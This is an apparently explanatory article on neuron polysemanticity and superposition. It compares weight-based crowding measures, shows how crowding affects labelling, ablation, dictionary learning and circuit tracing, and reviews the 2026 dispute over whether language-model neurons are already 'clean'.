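The test is stricter than the theorem justifies. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits, and ordinary training is not designed to find it. An SAE with looser limits can therefore be more polysemantic than one with tighter limits, in which case even a perfectly accurate score would fail the test. The results are good evidence that the scores disagree, but weaker evidence about which of them are wrong.

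### The missing comparison in language models

No published study appears to have applied several weight-based crowding measures to the same neurons of a large language model and compared the rankings, so it is unknown how often the measures disagree in such models. Avrahamy and colleagues came close, but they compared only one measure, vocabulary kurtosis, with a set of neurons already known to promote single concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched neurons to transcoder features but did not test whether another measure ranked the neurons in the same order.

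The calculation itself would be feasible for a layer of Gemma 3 4B. One could estimate $W$ by multiplying the neurons' input weights by a dictionary's feature directions. Feature dimensionality can then be computed from the frame operator $WW^T$, which has only 10,240 rows and columns, one for each neuron. This avoids calculating all of the roughly 34 billion pairs of columns that $W$ would have with 262,144 features. Spread can be computed from the rows of $W$ alone, and vocabulary kurtosis requires only the neurons' weights and the output matrix.

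The result would depend on how the researcher combined a gated neuron's two input vectors, scaled the neurons and treated tiny loadings. Vocabulary kurtosis is often calculated from output weights, so it could differ from spread simply because a neuron reads one set of features and writes another. Weights can fail to match even when a layer reproduces a neuron's effect, so a missing feature match would not prove that the dictionary lacks the neuron's function.

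Measures calculated from the same dictionary would also share its errors, which could inflate their agreement. Calculating one measure from each of two dictionaries would prevent this, and repeating each measure with both would show how stable its ranking is. If spread and interference then agreed much less within a layer than they do under the random-sign null, the likely cause would be cancellation between neurons, as in neurons 1 to 4.

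## What the disagreement means for interpretability methods

Whether crowding is a problem depends on the researcher's goal. The number of features that load on a neuron matters for labeling it, while the overlap between feature directions matters for tracing connections between features. Most methods therefore treat neurons 1 to 4 in the five-neuron example very differently from neuron 5.

| Method | Depends mainly on | Neurons 1 to 4 | Neuron 5 |
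|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a neuron one label | Largest share of the squared loadings | Best label explains 25% of the variance | One label for each sign works |
| Removing a neuron to remove a feature | Spread, and how much of the feature the neuron holds | Weakens four features by a quarter each | Removes both features |
| Removing a feature's direction | Overlap | Removes only that feature | Removes both features |
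| Learning a dictionary | Overlap, and how often features coincide | Can recover all four features | Fails when both features are equally active |
| Reading connections from feature directions | Overlap | No false connections | A false connection as strong as the true one |

### Labelling a neuron

For uncorrelated features of variance 1, a label that names feature $i$ explains the share $p_i$ of the neuron's variance. The spread $s_k$ limits how good the best label can be:

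$$\frac1{s_k}\le \max_i p_i\le\frac1{\sqrt{s_k}} .$$

With a spread of 4, the best label explains between 25 and 50 per cent of the variance. Neurons 1 to 4 are at the lower limit. The neuron with one loading of 1 and a hundred of 1/10, whose spread is 3.96, is close to the upper limit. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* that single-pass methods for describing neurons work poorly when a neuron responds to several concepts. Their method uses several cooperating AI agents instead.

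How good a label looks also depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations. For example, a ReLU neuron might have one loading of 1 and eight of 1/4, with its nine features appearing one at a time, equally often and with value 1. A label for the strongest feature would then cover only 11 per cent of the neuron's responses, but 67 per cent of its total squared activation and all of its responses above 0.3.

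### Removing a neuron or a feature

Researchers often test what a neuron does by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or some other fixed value. In the toy model, setting neuron $k$ to zero changes the reading of feature $i$, before the bias and the ReLU, by

$$-W_{ki}h_k=-W_{ki}^2x_i-\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ki}W_{kj}x_j .$$

The first term is the support the feature loses. As a fraction of the feature's full signal, it equals $W_{ki}^2/\|w_i\|^2$, which is a share of the feature's column rather than of the neuron's row. Neuron 1 holds a quarter of each of its four features, so removing it reduces their readings to three quarters of full strength. Neuron 5 holds all of features 5 and 6, so removing it to suppress feature 5 also removes feature 6.

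Ablating a neuron may have little effect on a feature even when the neuron helps represent it, because other neurons may hold the rest of the feature. In a network with separate input and output weights, their product replaces $W_{ki}^2$.

Some researchers replace the activation with its value on another text rather than with zero. This adds the other text's features to the output. If the other text activates only feature 5, neuron 5 takes the value 1, and the model detects feature 5 in an input that does not contain it.

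A more targeted edit removes a feature's direction from the whole hidden vector:

$$h'=h-(u_i\cdot h)\,u_i .$$

Removing feature 1 this way changes the activations of neurons 1 to 4 but leaves the readings of features 2 to 4 unchanged, because their directions are orthogonal to feature 1's. Removing feature 5 this way still removes feature 6. High spread is therefore an obstacle to editing neurons, but not to editing directions if they are known.

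### Splitting neurons and learning dictionaries

Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders search for the unknown feature directions. Features 1 to 4 need only a different set of axes, but their variances aren't enough to find it. If the four features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the activations of neurons 1 to 4 are too, and principal component analysis cannot determine which axes are right. A dictionary can find them because the features are sparse, which distinguishes their directions from mixtures.

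A dictionary for neuron 5 needs two directions, $+1$ and $-1$, in a single dimension. No dictionary can recover the two features when they cancel.

A neuron can also be split without a dictionary for the whole layer. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) divided polysemantic neurons in ResNet image classifiers into "virtual" neurons, each defined by the part of the network relevant to one of the neuron's features. In an evaluation with CLIP, this separated the features better than methods based on activations. The method relies on the features reaching the neuron by different routes, a property that spread and overlap do not measure.

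If neurons are not crowded, a dictionary of features may be unnecessary. Many transcoder features already copy single neurons, and a dictionary adds its own errors.

### Reading circuits from weights

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out part of a network's computation. Tracing one from neuron to neuron is difficult if each neuron has many features, even if the features don't overlap. In the example, a later unit that detects feature 1 has weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ on neurons 1 to 4, and one that detects feature 2 has weights $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. These weights differ only in sign, so the two units look the same in a circuit diagram that ignores signs.

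Working with feature directions solves this problem but makes overlap important. Suppose a later unit should respond to feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ and has the weight vector $r=\sum_i a_iw_i$. Its apparent connection to feature $j$ is

$$r\cdot w_j=a_j\|w_j\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The sum is an interference weight, and it is zero for any unit that reads only features 1 to 4. A unit that reads feature 5 also has a connection of $-1$ to feature 6, equal in magnitude to its connection to feature 5.

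In a large dictionary, small chance overlaps can hide real connections. In the earlier example of 262,144 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, a unit's largest cosine similarity to any direction by chance is about 0.09. A real connection with a cosine similarity of 0.2 would therefore stand out, while one of 0.06 would rank behind about 600 chance overlaps.

*Circuit Insights* (October 2025) reports that some features' strongest weight connections were meaningful, while others' looked random. Interference could explain the random-looking ones if those features' real connections are weak or numerous. But a random-looking list could also mean that the dictionary learned a poor feature, so it does not measure crowding. Ranking connections by their effect on real text, as Turner and colleagues did, helps to recover weak but important ones, but it requires running the model.

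### Comparing two networks

Researchers also compare networks by how similarly they respond to the same inputs. Papers from October 2025 and April 2026 report that these similarity scores fall when two networks pack the same features differently. The size of the drop depends on the kind of score and the kind of packing.

Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each of features 1 to 4, and another combines them as neurons 1 to 4 of the example do. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every neuron in the first network has a correlation of $\pm\tfrac12$ with every neuron in the second. Matching neurons one to one therefore gives a score of 0.5, but a linear regression from one network to the other fits perfectly, because the two differ only by a rotation or reflection.

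Different overlaps affect regression as well. Let two networks each store four features in two dimensions, but pair them differently:

$$h_A=(x_1-x_2,\;x_3-x_4),\qquad h_B=(x_1-x_3,\;x_2-x_4).$$

The two networks store the same four features, but if those features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear prediction of $h_B$ from $h_A$ explains half the variance of $h_B$. If the features are sparse and non-negative, applying a ReLU to each hidden number and to its negative recovers them almost completely from either network, so the features recovered from the two networks are nearly identical.

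A common score that ignores rotations, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), also gives 1/2 here. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, it equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W_A^{T}W_A\,W_B^{T}W_B)}{\|W_A^{T}W_A\|_F\,\|W_B^{T}W_B\|_F},$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two matrices of overlaps. The score therefore does not depend on spread, but it does depend on which features overlap. If two layers each spread $n$ features evenly over $m$ dimensions in unrelated random arrangements, their expected CKA is about $m/n$. With four times as many features as dimensions, it is about 0.25 even when the features are the same.

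Real features are correlated, so two networks may arrange them more similarly than this calculation assumes. Still, a low score does not show that two networks have learned different features unless the comparison also accounts for how each network packs its features.

### The dispute over "clean" neurons

In October 2026, a debate began about whether neurons are crowded at all. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. He had helped find some of these examples, including a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

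Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses make the explanation more convincing than if it rested only on the original cats and cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Under the revised description, the neuron could be called a detector of one thing or of two.

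Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had taken this as superposition, which would allow later neurons to recover the car feature from the combination. He now reports that no later neuron does this. Checking whether later neurons recover the feature is a better test of superposition than checking whether the dog neurons respond to cars, because superposition requires the network to be able to recover the features.

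The essay's strongest evidence against a shortage of neurons comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by up to 300-fold, smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

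The basic toy model of superposition would not show this behaviour, because its features are independent and a network gains little by replacing several of them with one broader concept. But Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on correlated features. When those models had too few dimensions, groups of correlated features collapsed into their principal component, which is in effect one broader feature. The retraining result resembles this collapse, although it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

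He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new but related meanings during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A feature list with letter strings would count at least two features on this neuron, but the neuron's history is a reason to treat them as one family.

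### How the audits judged neurons

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He notes that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations, the layer's depth, the density of subcircuits and what one counts as "one thing". He does not include a spread or an overlap calculated from weights among these factors.

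A neuron's weak activations often reflect meanings related to its main one. The neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Poor tools can also make related meanings look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's responses seemed unrelated because the audit tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". In another case, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron for "pr" also responded to encoded web addresses, which contained "pr" words when decoded.

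As thezvi points out, the 90 per cent figure is not comparable with the figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the criterion all differ, and the newer figure counts poles instead of neurons. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata judged about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase from 1.7 per cent, but better tools or a more permissive criterion could.

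*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper dated 10 November and co-written by Cammarata, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons on each input. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations to zero on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

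Tigges and colleagues looked for a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and how later neurons used its output, then grouping similar subcircuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their analysis uses weights through the connections it traces on particular texts, so it measures how the model uses a neuron on those texts, not the neuron's geometry.

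AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given this description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with a simulation based on the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Agents could use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

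These tests are more demanding than checking whether the examples seem to have something in common. But a description can score high accuracy against random text and still be an unreliable predictor of a rare response. If a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge selects will activate the neuron. The simulation result is therefore important additional evidence, though it covers only strong activations.

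### Objections and definitions

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times also reports the concern that someone can understand part of what a neuron does without being sure the picture is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with other neurons.

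Other critics addressed broader claims. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate does not contradict the audit, since researchers can know the main meaning of most neurons without knowing how those neurons produce a model's behaviour.

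The objection that the definition is too loose is harder to settle, because neither side has a fixed list of features. The InceptionV1 neuron has two features if the list includes "cat face" and "car front", but only one if it has "V shape" instead. Cammarata does not think much depends on where one draws this line, and considers it more important why things share a neuron. "V shape" is the better label for predicting when the neuron will respond, provided it also predicts new cases, but the neuron is still crowded for someone who wants to use it to detect cats.

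Counting poles instead of neurons also changes the result. Nine of the ten poles in the five-neuron example respond to at least one feature. The positive pole of neuron 1 has four features, the six poles of neurons 2 to 4 have two each, and the two poles of neuron 5 have one each. Neuron 5 would therefore count as clean, although it is the only neuron whose features interfere with each other.

This result is reasonable for labelling, since one label describes each side of neuron 5 well. It would be misleading for tracing connections or removing features. A high proportion of clean poles therefore supports using neurons as units to describe, but it does not show that interference is low.

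A layer can contain many more features than neurons even if every neuron has one main feature. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons has its own feature with a loading of 1. Now add a feature that has a loading of 1/10 on 100 of those neurons. Its direction also has length 1, but it contributes only 1 per cent of the squared loadings on each of the 100 neurons, so their spread is 1.02. The added feature has half a dimension to itself, because its squared overlaps with the 100 original features add up to 1.

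Adding 10,000 such features, spread evenly over the layer, leaves each neuron with one loading of 1 and a hundred of size 1/10, for a spread of 3.96. If few features are active at a time, the neuron's strong activations still come almost entirely from its main feature, and a rater who looks only at those will find one function. Yet the layer represents 20,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. Audits based on strong activations cannot rule out this arrangement.

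Tigges and colleagues found that ablating most weak activations had only a modest effect on the loss, which limits how much such weak features can matter on average. But the average can hide larger effects on rare inputs. Nanda's concern about completeness applies mainly to those inputs, and resolving it would require testing the weak activations directly.

### What a study should report

Researchers who call a neuron crowded should name the measure they used. For gated neurons, they should also say whether they counted the two poles separately and which of the three weight vectors they used. If they based an audit on activations, they need to state the threshold, because weak and strong activations can give very different counts.

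The study should then identify the list of features it uses. For a learned dictionary, it should report the dictionary's size, the activations it was trained on, and how many of its features reappear when training is repeated from a different starting point. For descriptions written by people or language models, it should give the rule for deciding whether two meanings count as one. Applying both a broad and a narrow rule to the same neurons would show how much of the disagreement about "one main job" comes from the choice of rule.

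The study should also explain its normalisation: how it sets the scale of neurons and features, whether it includes the gains of normalisation layers, and how it treats small loadings.

Finally, the score needs a null for comparison. Random signs provide one for interference, and a neuron with random loadings could provide one for spread. In the five-neuron example, the random neuron has a spread of about 2.7, so neurons 1 to 4 are more crowded than the null and neuron 5 is less so. With the dictionary of 262,144 random directions, a neuron with a random weight vector has a spread of about 87,000. The neuron that matched one additional feature perfectly had a spread of about 9,500, which is large but only about a ninth of the random value.

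Human and automated judgements need a null too, because people can often find a common theme in unrelated examples. An audit could include artificial neurons made by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen real ones. Let $f$ be the fraction of these mixtures that raters accept as having one job. If raters also accept every neuron that really has one job, and accept the rest at the rate $f$, the true proportion is

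$$t=\frac{a-f}{1-f},$$

where $a$ is the proportion they accept in the real layer. With $a=0.9$, a false acceptance rate of 20 per cent would give a true proportion of 87.5 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent would give 80 per cent. This control would show how loose the definition is in practice. It might still underestimate false acceptances if the unrelated meanings on real neurons are more alike than those in random mixtures.
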